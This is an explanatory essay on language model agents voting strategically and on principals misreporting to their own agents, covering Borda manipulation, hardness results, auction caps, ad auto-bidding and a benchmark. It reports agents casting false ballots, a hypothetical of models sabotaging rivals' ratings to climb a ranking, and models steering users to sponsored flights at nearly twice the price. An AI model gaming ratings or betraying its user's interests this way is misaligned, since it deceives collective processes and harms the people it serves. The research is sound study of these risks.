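A family applying to schools under deferred acceptance can safely tell its agent to submit the family's true ranking. Voters have no equally safe instruction, because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that no reasonable voting rule for three or more candidates is strategy-proof. Honest voting has therefore depended on voters lacking the information or skill to find a profitable misreport, or the wish to cast it. Language model agents may well have the information and the skill, but no published study seems to have measured how often they vote strategically.

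### One false ballot in a Borda election

Under the Borda count with four candidates, each ballot gives 3 points to the candidate ranked first, 2 to the second, 1 to the third and 0 to the last. Suppose three voters rank the candidates B A C D, and a fourth ranks them A B C D. The fifth voter is an agent whose principal's true ranking is also A B C D.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three voters: B A C D | 6 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
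| One voter: A B C D | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent, honest: A B C D | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total with the honest ballot** | 12 | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| Agent, strategic: A C D B | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total with the strategic ballot** | 12 | 11 | 6 | 1 |

If the agent votes honestly, B wins by 13 to 12. If it reports the ranking A C D B, A wins by 12 to 11. The false ballot takes two points from B, the principal's second choice, and gives them to candidates who can't win. A's score stays the same because the honest ballot also ranks A first.

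Three of the five voters rank B first, so the agent has overturned a majority. It could not have done this under plurality, which counts only first choices, or under any other rule that always elects a candidate whom most voters rank first.

The agent also needed to know a lot about the other ballots. Of the 24 rankings it could have submitted, only A C D B and A D C B elect A outright. If one of B's supporters had ranked A last, the same false ballot would have failed by 11 to 10.

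### How much a voter needs to know

A voter needs some information about the election to vote strategically, but under plurality she needs very little. *An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that she can tell from the current scores alone whether a strategic vote would help.

A voter needs more information if she refuses to take risks. *It's Not All Black and White* (2025) considers a voter who misreports only when doing so might help her and can't hurt her, whatever the ballots she hasn't seen. With 20 voters and four candidates, she must know at least 11 other ballots under plurality. Under anti-plurality, where each voter votes against one candidate and the candidate with the fewest such votes wins, the minimum is between four and six. A few ballots can show under this rule that one candidate has no chance, which makes it safe to vote against someone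 else.

Agents that vote among themselves may know nearly all the ballots, unlike voters in a national election. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) studies systems in which several models discuss a problem and then settle on an answer, in some versions by voting. After the discussion, each agent has a good idea of what the others favour.

In the system that *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) describes, models answer questions and rate their competitors' answers, and the ratings produce a ranking of the models. A model can't rate itself, but it could still move up by giving its rivals low ratings, much as the agent in the Borda example gave B no points. The study did not instruct the models to compete, so the danger is hypothetical for now. The paper suggests dividing the models into groups, so that no model's ratings affect its own chances of moving up, if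 developers start to train models to climb such rankings.

### Can difficulty protect an election?

A profitable misreport may exist and still take too long to find. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, proposed this as a way around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To manipulate an election, a voter has to compute a ballot that gets her a better result.
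2. Under some voting rules, this computation is NP-hard.
3. NP-hard problems take too long to solve in practice.
4. Under those rules, then, voters can't manipulate elections in practice.

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for a large family of problems for which no fast method is known. A method is fast in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

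A voter can guess at a successful misreport instead of computing one. *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote* (Walsh, 2009) summarises a theorem by Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Noam Nisan about elections with three candidates. If the rule treats all candidates alike and is far from dictatorial, then for at least one voter a random misreport succeeds with a probability that shrinks no faster than one over the number of voters. This probability is large enough to matter in a committee vote, though it is negligible in a city election.

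Computing a strategic vote is also easy under most familiar rules. Bartholdi and colleagues gave a simple procedure that works for plurality, Borda and several other rules. The voter puts the candidate they want elected first, then fills each lower place with any candidate who can go there without stopping the first from winning. In the Borda example, the agent puts A first. B can't go second, because it would then have 13 points to A's 12, so C goes second. B can't go third either, because it would tie with A at 12, so D goes third and B last.

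The procedure fails for second-order Copeland, a rule related to the tie-breaks that chess federations use. Candidates score by the number of rivals they beat head to head, and if two are tied, the one whose defeated rivals have the higher total score wins. Helping your favourite can therefore help her opponents too, and Bartholdi and colleagues proved that finding a profitable misreport is NP-hard. Bartholdi and Orlin (1991), in *Single transferable vote resists strategic voting*, proved the same for single transferable vote, which people use in public elections. In its single-winner form, also called instant runoff, the candidate with the fewest first places drops out, each of her ballots passes to the next remaining candidate on it, and this repeats until someone has a majority. Faliszewski and Procaccia (2010), in *AI's War on Manipulation*, named only one other natural rule, ranked pairs,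 that was known to be this hard for a single voter to manipulate.

Even these proofs don't apply to an election with few candidates. With only five candidates, a computer can try every ranking, as it can with five schools. Bartholdi and colleagues acknowledged this. The hard elections in the proof for instant runoff are large because each one encodes a puzzle about choosing sets of three elements that together cover a larger set. In the lecture slides *Complexity of Voting* (Endriss, 2009), a puzzle with $m$ sets and $n$ elements becomes an election with $5m + n + 3$ candidates, so ten sets and nine elements require 62 candidates.

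NP-hardness also concerns only the worst case, so almost every real election could still be easy to manipulate. Bartholdi and colleagues replied that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem has the same weakness, since it guarantees only that some manipulable elections exist. That is a fair answer to a theorist, but an organiser needs to know whether manipulation is hard in the elections she will hold.

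Walsh tested this for instant runoff. He generated millions of elections with up to 128 candidates, assumed that one voter knew all the other ballots, and had a program search for a ballot that voter could cast to elect a chosen candidate. The program always found one or proved that none existed within a few minutes, and usually within seconds. The best general upper bound for such a search was more than $10^{26}$ steps with 128 candidates, but with random ballots each extra candidate added only about 0.8 percent to the work. The search was also easy in elections based on real votes, including ten science teams' rankings of 32 spacecraft trajectories for NASA. It took longer only when there were many voters and many candidates, and in those elections one ballot could hardly ever change the result.

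Much less difficulty than NP-hardness was probably enough to deter human voters from manipulation. Few people would work through even the simple procedure for manipulating Borda before a committee vote. Faliszewski and Procaccia warned in 2010 that software agents have the patience and computing power to do so, and no moral obligation to vote honestly. If it knew the other ballots, an agent that can write and run code could test all 3.6 million rankings of ten candidates. To make manipulation difficult for such an agent, an organiser would do better to hide the ballots than to choose a complicated rule.

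### Neural networks that learned to manipulate

Even when ballots are hidden, voters can learn about each other's preferences from polls and rumours. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) tested how well a voter can manipulate an election with such information. They trained more than 100,000 small neural networks in 26 sizes to vote strategically under eight voting rules, in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates.

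Each network received one voter's utilities (numbers for how much she values each candidate) and one of six kinds of information about the electorate, such as how many voters put each candidate first, or only who would win if everyone voted honestly. It then chose one of the possible rankings. In training, the researchers marked the rankings that would have served the voter best.

They measured success as the voter's gain over honest voting, divided by the difference in value between her favourite and least favourite candidates. If the principal in the Borda example values A at 1, B at 0.8 and D at 0, the false ballot scores 0.2. The score is negative when a false ballot leaves the voter worse off than honest voting. The benchmark was an ideal manipulator that knew every ballot and always chose the best response.

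Holliday and colleagues found that Borda was especially easy to exploit, even when the manipulator knew little. Jean-Charles de Borda himself is said to have described his method as "intended for only honest men". Manipulators often needed to know only which candidate in each pair would win a head-to-head vote. With this information, sufficiently large networks learned to profit under all eight rules in two of the three models used to generate voters, though the size of the profit varied greatly. First-place counts were much less useful. With six candidates, they allowed profitable manipulation only under plurality and possibly Borda.

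The networks had little success manipulating instant runoff, although the ideal manipulator could exploit it more than some other rules. Its protection therefore depends heavily on the manipulator not knowing the other ballots. A committee of agents would lose much of that protection if they could read one another's ballots in a shared conversation.

Minimax and Split Cycle were the rules most resistant to strategic voting overall. Both elect any candidate who beats every other head to head. If no candidate does, Minimax chooses the one whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, and Split Cycle disregards the narrowest victory in each cycle of victories. When the researchers placed voters and candidates at random points on a plane and had voters prefer nearby candidates, even the best networks could not gain by voting strategically under either rule.

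Holliday and colleagues also included Nanson's method, which repeatedly removes candidates with below-average Borda scores. Manipulating it is NP-hard when the number of candidates is unlimited. The networks learned to benefit from manipulating it in the other two models of the electorate, because they could gain on average without solving every case.

These networks are much simpler than language models, and each was trained for a single purpose on elections of a fixed size. They show how much a specialized network can gain from the information. A language model would have to find the same strategies from a description of the rules, or write a program to find them.

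### A benchmark without language model results

In *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark to test for strategic voting. It contains 600 elections, each with five voters and three to five candidates, divided equally among plurality, Borda, approval voting, instant runoff and Copeland's method. In approval voting, a ballot is a list of acceptable candidates. Copeland's method counts head-to-head victories. The model plays one voter and sees its assigned ranking, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order.

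For each election, a program tries every ballot the model could cast and records which ones would elect a candidate the voter prefers to the one an honest ballot would elect. Such a ballot exists in exactly half of the elections. The researchers can therefore tell from the ballot cast, without interpreting the model's explanation, whether the model missed an opportunity, tried to exploit one and failed, or misreported when it had nothing to gain.

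Four prompts vary the model's instructions. One asks it to vote according to its true preferences, and another tells it to get the best winner it can. A third reminds it that honest voting is important for collective decisions. The last addresses it as an expert in computational social choice and asks for the best ballot. Comparing the answers should help show whether a model that votes honestly is unwilling or unable to manipulate.

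The paper reports no results from language models yet. The planned experiment would collect 9,600 responses from four models under the four prompts, but so far the paper gives only the scores of simple policies for comparison. In elections where a profitable misreport exists, an honest voter never finds one, the exhaustive program always does, and a voter who picks a ballot at random does 22 percent of the time.

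| Rule | Random ballot succeeds | Average gain from the best ballot, in places |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 26.9% | 1.32 |
| Borda | 12.8% | 1.32 |
| Approval | 18.7% | 1.10 |
| Instant runoff | 29.9% | 1.32 |
| Copeland | 21.7% | 1.25 |

A model that finds a profitable ballot in a quarter of these elections has therefore shown almost no skill. Under plurality, a random voter does this well because only first place counts. If exactly one candidate is worth switching to, a random ballot ranks that candidate first with probability 1/3, 1/4 or 1/5 in elections with three, four or five candidates, an average of 26 percent.

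Profitable ballots are rarest under Borda, yet neural networks exploited that rule easily. This could be because the few profitable ballots follow a simple pattern, such as ranking the favourite first and its strongest rival last. A model that follows this pattern could manipulate Borda very well without being able to simulate any voting rule.

The planned settings may underestimate what agents can do. Responses are limited to 256 tokens, and the prompts ask only for a ballot. Khaleti and colleagues found that small models solved unfamiliar bidding problems much better when they had room to reason, and the same may be true of voting. An agent with access to a computer could also copy the benchmark's own exhaustive search. A model that scores low without such help might therefore still manipulate successfully when deployed as an agent.

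### Indirect evidence about language model voters

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues found no peer-reviewed study that measures these success and failure rates, so the available evidence is indirect. Current models know much of the theory. One question in *Social Choice Quiz Results* asked which of five properties a voting rule has. Eight of eleven answers from language models were correct, and none wrongly listed the rule as strategy-proof. But knowing that a rule can be manipulated is much easier than finding a ballot that exploits it.

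Agents will also misreport a ranking when the rules reward it. The agents acting as applicants in Hoshino and colleagues' work on school choice did this, and were more successful under simple rules than under complicated ones. If voting is similar, agents will manipulate plurality voting competently but make mistakes that leave them worse off under rules with several rounds.

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) includes a game in which agents elect a leader over several rounds and send one another messages. In one transcript, an agent tells an independent candidate that its candidacy is weakening their side and adds, "Please stop splintering the vote and rally behind Agent 2." The agent came up with a familiar argument for tactical voting, but the transcript doesn't show how often agents vote against their own preferences.

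A model's ballot can also differ from its true ranking for non-strategic reasons. In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues compared the votes of GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, two models from 2023, with those of people in an earlier experiment. The models' votes changed with the voting method and the order in which the options appeared. Giving the models different personas reduced some of these biases. Newer models may be less sensitive, but anyone who measures strategic voting has to rule out order effects first.

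Suppose everyone in the Borda election means to vote honestly, but an agent for one of B's supporters ranks A above B because A was listed first. A then wins by 13 to 12. An observer who saw only the ballots might suspect strategic voting. Rerunning the election with the candidates listed in a different order would expose the mistake, because only a biased agent would change its ranking to match the new order.

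Such errors may matter less in other settings. *Generative AI voting* (2026) considers assistants that vote on behalf of people who would otherwise abstain, and concludes that fair methods of collective choice are resilient to models' biases and inconsistencies. But resilience to errors does not protect against an agent that deliberately misreports its preferences to change the result.

### Does an honest agent serve its principal?

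In the Borda example, an agent that always votes honestly gets its principal B when it could have got her A. If she cares only about who wins, the agent's honesty leaves her with an outcome one place lower in her ranking.

Agents on the other side can lose more by voting honestly. Suppose B's three supporters all use agents that habitually vote honestly. They are a majority and would win if everyone were honest, but one strategic opponent makes them lose. Any one of their agents could have prevented this by ranking A last. Their honesty also makes the opponent's task easier, because anyone who knows their preferences can predict their ballots. Nokia's *Designing fair elections for intelligent agents* describes this as a hidden inequality, in which every vote formally counts equally but well-informed strategic voters have more influence.

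The same problem occurs among people. In Florida in 2000, George W. Bush beat Al Gore by 537 votes, while 97,488 people voted for Ralph Nader. Elkind, Grandi and colleagues (2018) note in *Cognitive Hierarchy and Voting Manipulation* that an overwhelming majority of Nader's supporters preferred Gore to Bush. None of them could have changed the result alone. But if thousands of people delegated their votes to the same model, its developer's decision about whether it should vote honestly could determine the winner.

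The outcome can be worse when every voter manipulates than when every voter is honest. Suppose all five voters in the Borda example put their favourite first and its main rival last. Three report B C D A and two report A C D B. C gets 10 points, B gets 9, A gets 6 and D gets 5. C wins, although all five voters prefer both A and B to C. Faliszewski and Procaccia describe a similar case in a town of 209 voters, where two evenly matched camps each rank the other's candidate lower than they honestly would and elect an option that only seven people support.

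Agents that run on the same model may be especially prone to casting strategic votes that backfire when others do the same. In an example from Elkind and colleagues, relabelled here, four voters each approve two of three candidates. Two voters rank the candidates Y > Z > X, one ranks them X > Z > Y and one Z > Y > X. Ties go to X first, then Y, then Z. If everyone votes honestly, Z wins with four approvals. Either of the two Y supporters can get Y elected by approving X instead of Z, but if both do it, X and Y tie at three and X, their last choice, wins. To elect Y, exactly one of them must vote strategically, but two copies of a model with the same instructions and information will tend to make the same choice.

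A more careful agent would account for other strategic voters. Elkind and colleagues show that doing so is feasible under plurality but NP-hard when each voter approves four or more candidates. As with other hardness results, small elections may still be easy. The agent would also need to know which other voters are strategic, and it cannot get that information through computation.

An agent that lacks such knowledge gains little on average by misreporting. In the benchmark's manipulable elections, the best ballots improved the result by an average of 1.26 places, while random ballots improved it by only 0.05 because the losses from some nearly cancelled the gains from others. An agent that cares only about the result should therefore vote honestly unless it has good information about the other ballots and has checked what its own ballot would do.

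Some principals would not want their agent to cast a false ballot even then. Elkind and colleagues call voters ideological if they prefer to express their true views even when a false ballot would get them a better winner. An agent that manipulates on behalf of such a voter fails her, just as an honest agent fails a voter who wants to win by any ballot the rules allow. A principal's ranking of the candidates doesn't show which kind of voter she is, so the agent has to ask her.

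The organiser can make the answer matter less by keeping ballots secret and choosing a rule that is hard to exploit. Under Minimax, the agent in the Borda example could not have elected A with any ballot, so its principal would have lost nothing from an honest vote.

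## Should people tell their own agent the truth?

The voter in the Borda election gave her agent her true ranking, so the only question was what the agent would do with it. But a principal can misreport to her own agent. A shopper might claim to be poorer than she is, and a bidder might claim to want a painting more than she does. Strategy-proofness doesn't determine whether these lies are wise, because it covers only the messages that reach the mechanism, and the shopper and bidder are lying to their agents.

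A principal can have good reason to be honest with her agent even when the agent is not honest with the mechanism, and the reverse is also possible. In a first-price auction, a good agent bids less than its principal's value, but she still does best to tell it her true value. In a second-price auction, a principal can have a reason to lie to an agent that bids exactly what she says, if somebody has limited its bids.

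### The agent becomes part of the mechanism

In *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, Dube (2026) treats an agent as a function $\pi_i$ from reports to messages. A principal with type $\theta_i$ reports $t_i$, the agent sends $\pi_i(t_i)$, and the original rule $g$ turns everyone's messages into an outcome. The principal therefore faces a new mechanism, $g \circ \pi$, in which her message is a report of her type. The revelation principle uses the same construction, but there the designer chooses the function to make honesty optimal, and a shopping agent's function may not have been chosen that way.

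A principal can't get every message she might want. If an agent never bids above 300, no report will make it bid 400. The agent's range, $\mathrm{Reach}_i$, is the set of messages that some report would produce. Let $U_i(m \mid \theta_i)$ be the principal's expected payoff from message $m$ when her true type is $\theta_i$ and the other principals are honest with their agents. The agent's within-range regret is

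$$W_i(\theta_i) = \max_{m \in \mathrm{Reach}_i} U_i(m \mid \theta_i) - U_i(\pi_i(\theta_i) \mid \theta_i),$$

and the most that the principal can gain by misreporting to it is

$$G_i(\theta_i) = \max_{t_i} U_i(\pi_i(t_i) \mid \theta_i) - U_i(\pi_i(\theta_i) \mid \theta_i).$$

Dube proves that the most a person can gain by lying to their agent equals the within-range regret. As $t_i$ runs through all possible reports, $\pi_i(t_i)$ runs through exactly the messages in the range, so both maxima cover the same payoffs, and the subtracted terms are identical. Honesty towards the agent is therefore optimal exactly when within-range regret is zero.

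The theorem is close to a restatement of the definitions. The range contains whatever reports can produce, so the theorem amounts to the claim that the gain from lying equals the gain from the best lie. Dube acknowledges that the identity "generalizes and renames" an earlier result by Yoav Kolumbus and Noam Nisan.

A tester can still use the identity to calculate how much a lie would gain, by feeding an agent many reports and recording its messages. The tester doesn't need to catch anyone lying. The identity also separates the temptation to lie from the agent's overall quality. Ordinary regret compares an agent's message with every message the mechanism accepts. An agent that always bids zero has high ordinary regret but no within-range regret, because no report changes its bid. In 60,000 random games that Dube generated, within-range regret was smaller than ordinary regret in 58 percent.

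Dube calls an agent loyal if, among the messages it can send, it sends the one that is best for the reported type. By this definition, the agent that always bids zero is loyal, but an agent that tries to help its principal and miscalculates is not. GPT-4o bids about 88 percent of its value in second-price auctions, even though it has no interest that competes with its principal's. If it always bids 88 percent of the value it is told, a principal who values an item at 10 should report 11.36 so that it bids 10.

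The best value to report depends on both the agent and the auction. If an agent bids exactly the value it is given, its principal should report her true value in a second-price auction and understate it in a first-price one. If the agent already shades its first-price bids by the right amount, she should report her true value in a first-price auction too.

### A cap that rewards exaggeration

Suppose Ana values a painting at 200 in a first-price auction, and her only rival's bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300. A bid of $b$ wins with probability $b/300$ and then earns her $200 - b$, so her expected surplus is $b(200-b)/300$. The best bid is 100, with an expected surplus of 33.3. Her agent bids half of whatever value she reports, so she gets the best bid by reporting 200 and has no reason to lie.

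Now the company that runs the agent adds a soft cap to prevent overspending. Bids up to 40 pass unchanged, and above that each extra unit counts for only 0.4:

$$c(b) = 40 + 0.4(b - 40) \quad \text{for } b > 40.$$

The agent still chooses 100, but the auction receives 64, and Ana's expected surplus falls to about 29.0. If she reports a value of 380, the agent chooses 190, the cap reduces this to 100, and her surplus returns to 33.3. She gains 4.3 by lying, which is the agent's within-range regret.

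Ana needs to know about the cap before she can use it. Without a cap, reporting 380 instead of 200 makes the agent bid 190 and lowers her expected surplus from 33.3 to 6.3. She would therefore have to be at least 86 percent sure that the cap exists for the lie to be worth the risk. A smaller exaggeration would require less certainty, but a principal who knows nothing about her agent's limits is usually better off telling it the truth.

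### What a constraint has to give up

Dube also proves a result about constraints on agents in general. It applies when one message in the agent's unconstrained range is strictly best for the principal. A constraint can't have all of these properties at once:

- It binds, meaning that an honest report no longer produces the best message.
- Honesty remains optimal.
- Some report still produces the best message.

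To see why, suppose the best message is still reachable and honesty is optimal. The honest report must then yield the same payoff as the best message. No other message yields that payoff, so the honest report must produce the best message, and the constraint does not bind.

The table applies four constraints to Ana's agent.

| Constraint | Bid after honest report | Best reachable bid | Gain from lying | Surplus no report can recover |
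|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bid above 150 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft cap | 64 | 100 | 4.3 | 0 |
| No bid above 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 12.0 |
| Soft cap, and no bid above 80 | 64 | 80 | 3.0 | 1.3 |

In each row, the last two columns add up to how far the honest report falls short of 33.3. A designer who accepts a given shortfall can choose how much of it Ana can recover by lying, but can't eliminate the shortfall.

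This trilemma also follows quickly from its definitions. "Binding" includes cases where an agent misses the best bid through its own mistake, even if nobody has constrained it, so the theorem also applies to GPT-4o's shading.

"Best" here means best for the principal, who may want things that others have good reason to prevent. If Ana's bank sets a limit of 40 because she can't afford more, the limit can't work without the 12.0 loss of surplus. Dube extends the argument to the safety training of language models. If a safeguard changes a model's answer but leaves the original available to people who describe their purpose differently, honest users do worse than dishonest ones. A safeguard that removes the original answer altogether gives nobody a reason to lie. The theorem covers only this incentive, and Dube notes that it doesn't establish whether a misleading request that works would be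 easy to find.

Whether people have a reason to lie to their agent also depends on whether the agent considers a constraint when it chooses or someone alters its choice afterwards. Suppose Ana's employer pays for hotels up to 150 a night. One booking agent searches only the permitted hotels and picks the one she would like best, at 140. Another picks her overall favourite, at 180, and a filter then replaces it with the cheapest room in town. Ana has a reason to mislead the second agent. If she exaggerated how much she cares about price, it would choose the hotel at 140, which the filter would allow. Whatever the limit is, a user gains nothing by lying to an agent that picks the best permitted option for the preferences its user reports.

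The soft cap shows a disadvantage of letting the agent plan around a constraint. An agent that knew the formula would choose 190 on Ana's behalf so that the auction received 100. She could then be honest, but the cap would no longer lower her bid. A company that wants lower bids has to set a limit the agent can't undo.

### The test on 25 models

In July 2026 Dube ran this auction with 25 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. Dube instructed each model to maximise its client's expected surplus, but did not tell it that software would apply the soft cap to its bid. Dube sent each model 25 reported values, from 50 to 650, and calculated which report would have been best for a client at each of five true values.

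Seventeen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, bid half the reported value every time, up to a ceiling of 300. The table shows how this affects their clients.

| True value | Honest bid after cap | Surplus from honesty | Surplus from best report | Best report ÷ true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44 | 8.2 | 8.3 | 1.25 |
| 150 | 54 | 17.3 | 18.7 | 1.67 |
| 200 | 64 | 29.0 | 33.3 | 1.88 |
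| 250 | 74 | 43.4 | 52.1 | 2.00 |
| 300 | 84 | 60.5 | 74.9 | 2.00 |

Lying to the agent produced a gain with all 25 models. The average gain over the five values was 5.8 for the seventeen and as little as 2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. On average, the best report was 22 to 76 percent above the true value, depending on the model. The gain tended to be lower with the smaller models, but only because they bid imprecisely, so a small gain from lying is not a sign of a good agent.

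The gain from lying is not very surprising, because it follows arithmetically from the cap once a model bids half the reported value. The experiment does show that most of the models can find the best first-price bid, which fits the accurate bidding of newer models in other auction experiments.

Dube then repeated the test under second-price rules with five of the models, one from each company. Without a cap, their clients would have had no reason to lie, because all five bid the value they were told, up to 300. With the cap, the best report was on average 1.54 times the true value. If a client with a value of 200 reports it truthfully, the agent bids 200, the cap lowers the bid to 104, and the client's expected surplus is 51.3. Reporting 300 raises the capped bid to 144 and the expected surplus to 61.4. The client therefore gains by lying to the agent, even though the auction is strategy-proof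 and the agent tries to bid honestly.

To test whether placement matters, Dube replaced the cap with a menu of four permitted bids, at a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the reported value. Four of the five models chose half, so their clients did best by reporting their true value. GPT-4o chose three quarters, and its clients would have done best by understating their value by about a third. A user who had learned to exaggerate under the soft cap would therefore have hurt herself by exaggerating under the menu.

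Telling an agent about a constraint helps its client only if the agent can do the calculation. The menu is an easy test of this, because it always includes the best bid and so doesn't really constrain the models. Telling the five models the cap's formula was a harder test. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted their bids almost perfectly. The other three overcorrected, and their clients could gain between 9 and 14 by lying, compared with 5.8 when the models knew nothing about the cap.

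When Dube applied a hard cap of 40 to the bids already collected, no client of any model could gain by lying, but clients lost an average of 16.2 in expected surplus.

Dube imposed all these caps rather than taking them from any model's safety training, so the experiment can't show how much a real safeguard rewards dishonesty. The auction had one rival whose behaviour never changed, and the type was a single number. No people took part, so it is unknown how many users would notice such a cap or lie because of it.

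### When rivals' agents learn

Dube's definition holds the other agents' messages fixed while one principal changes her report, so it poorly describes software that learns from its rivals. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies regret-minimizing agents, which adjust their play over many rounds until no single fixed action would have done noticeably better.

In one of their examples, two firms each decide how much to produce. The market price is 1 minus their total output, and each unit costs 1/2 to make. If both firms tell their agents the true cost, each agent settles on an output of 1/6, and each firm earns 1/36. Suppose the first firm instead tells its agent that a unit costs only 3/8. Its agent raises output to 1/4, and the rival's agent learns to cut back to 1/8. The price falls to 5/8, but the first firm sells more and earns 1/32, 12.5 percent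 more than before. If both firms misreport, each choosing its best report given the other's, they each produce 1/5 and earn only 1/50.

Within-range regret does not capture this gain. With the rival's output fixed at 1/6, the first firm's best output is also 1/6, the amount its agent already produces after an honest report. The regret is therefore zero, but lying still raises the firm's profit because it changes what the rival's agent learns. Dube presents Kolumbus and Nisan's results as special cases of the identity, but they are special cases only if the definition also counts how the other agents react.

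Their companion paper, *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021), finds the same effect in repeated second-price auctions. When one bidder valued the item at 1 and the other at 0.5, the first bidder's agent won almost every time and paid about 0.27 on average, although honest bidding would have set the price at 0.5. The losing agent earns nothing whether it bids 0.5 or 0.1, so it has no reason to keep bidding its value, and its bids spread over the whole range below 0.5.

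A bidder can exploit this by exaggerating. Suppose she values the item at 0.4 and her rival values it at 0.5. She always loses if she reports her value honestly. If she tells her agent that her value is 1, the agent bids high, her rival's agent loses and its bids drift down. She then wins at an average price of about 0.27, for a surplus of roughly 0.13 per auction.

First-price auctions have the opposite result. A losing agent has a reason to bid up to its value, because it could win at that price. For a broad class of learning agents, Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if the bids settle, the bidder with the higher value wins and pays about the other's value. For the people who instruct the agents, the auction then works like a second-price auction, so they should tell their agents their true values.

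Language models may not behave like these learning programs. GPT-4o didn't improve with feedback, and several newer models bid almost exactly their value from the start. Against an agent that keeps bidding 0.5, the bidder who exaggerates would pay 0.5 for something worth 0.4 to her. She would need to know how her rival's agent works to tell whether lying to her own agent would help her.

### Budgets and targets in ad auctions

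Online advertisers already have to decide whether to tell their agent the truth. They give a bidding agent a budget, or a target for the average price of a sale, and the agent bids in a separate auction for each search query. Li and Tang (2022) point out in *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* that advertisers often can't avoid using the agent, because only the platform has the data and computing power to bid well.

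Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2023), in *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World*, ask whether advertisers should report their budgets and targets honestly to their bidding agents. They set a strict standard: every equilibrium between the agents after an honest report must be at least as good for the advertiser as every equilibrium after a misreport. First-price and second-price auctions fail this standard, as does any strategy-proof auction that treats bidders alike and keeps the same winner when all bids double.

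In their example, two advertisers compete for four queries under second-price rules.

| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Query 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to advertiser 1 | 2.1 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Value to advertiser 2 | 1 | 20 | 25 | 100 |

Advertiser 1 has a budget of 20 and advertiser 2 has a budget of 49. Each advertiser's agent multiplies all its values by a single factor to get its bids. With factors of 0.7 and 0.91, advertiser 1 wins the first two queries, worth 42.1 to her, and pays 19.1. Neither agent can afford another query, so this is an equilibrium. If she reports a budget of only 10, there is an equilibrium with factors of 1 and about 0.22. Her agent then bids 30 for the third query, and advertiser 2 can't afford to pay that in addition to the price of the fourth. She wins three queries, worth 72.1 to her, and pays 10.

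But she may not have needed to report the smaller budget. With the honest budget of 20, factors of 1 and 0.3 also form an equilibrium, and she wins the same three queries for 13.8. Whether the lie helps her depends on which equilibrium the agents would have reached without it.

Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, object to the strict standard because it compares the worst result of honesty with the best result of lying. An auction can therefore fail it just by having several equilibria. They instead compare worst with worst and best with best. By both tests, an advertiser with a price target can't gain in a second-price auction by reporting a lower target. Their theorems don't cover budgets.

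First-price auctions meet even the strict standard if every agent has to set its bids by multiplying all its values by a single factor. This isn't the best way to bid in a first-price auction, and Alimohammadi and colleagues warn that advertisers might get around the restriction by splitting one campaign into several.

### The cost of a full description

Designers of language model agents often assume that users will be honest. Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025) make this assumption explicitly in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, as does much earlier work on auctions of several items where bidders may want particular combinations. They built agents for these auctions that ask people questions in ordinary language and work out what each combination is worth to them. In simulations, the best design reached nearly efficient results with up to five times fewer questions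 than an older method.

Their auction gives people a reason not to be truthful, because a bidder who wins a combination of items pays the value her agent reported for it. If two items together are worth 10 to Ana and she tells her agent so, she pays 10 when she wins them and gains nothing. If she says 9 and still wins, she gains 1. One agent design also multiplies the values it has guessed by 0.75, to avoid overbidding, but doesn't change the values the bidder has stated. Ana might therefore pay less for a combination that the agent never asked her about.

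Honesty can also hurt the user when the agent is trying to help and there is no cap. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had an agent shop for headphones for consumers whose maximum price ranged from $50 to $500. Some agents got a description of the consumer, such as a consultant who travels often, but no amount. Others got only a budget and an order to keep it secret. A second model then read each conversation with the seller and estimated the most the consumer would pay.

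When agents had the description, the estimate rose by a dollar for every dollar increase in the true limit. With the secret budget, it rose by only 21 cents. Removing every mention of the consumer's job and lifestyle from the conversations hardly helped hide her limit, because the agent's questions and reactions to prices still revealed it. The researchers had written the descriptions to suggest particular spending levels, so real shoppers' limits may be harder to infer. The experiment also measured only what a seller could infer, not what sellers would then charge.

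Ana could protect herself by telling her agent she is poorer than she is, but it would then look for cheaper headphones than she wants. It may be better for her to say less but tell the truth. Dube similarly advises that a principal reveal only what the agent needs to reach the best outcome.

### Do agents serve their principals?

The law has long expected human agents to be loyal. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) applies this duty to a shopping agent whose platform has told it to favour certain sellers. If the agent passed over a lower price, the user has suffered a harm under agency law, even when the item she gets meets all her requirements.

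Language models readily follow such instructions. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models recommend flights for a company that earned commissions from some airlines. The system prompt suggested favouring those airlines but did not require it. Eighteen of the models recommended a sponsored flight more than half the time, even though it was nearly twice the price. The rate was 83 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 37 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 28 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus. These models date from 2025, and they differ too much to assume that a newer model would behave like any one of them.

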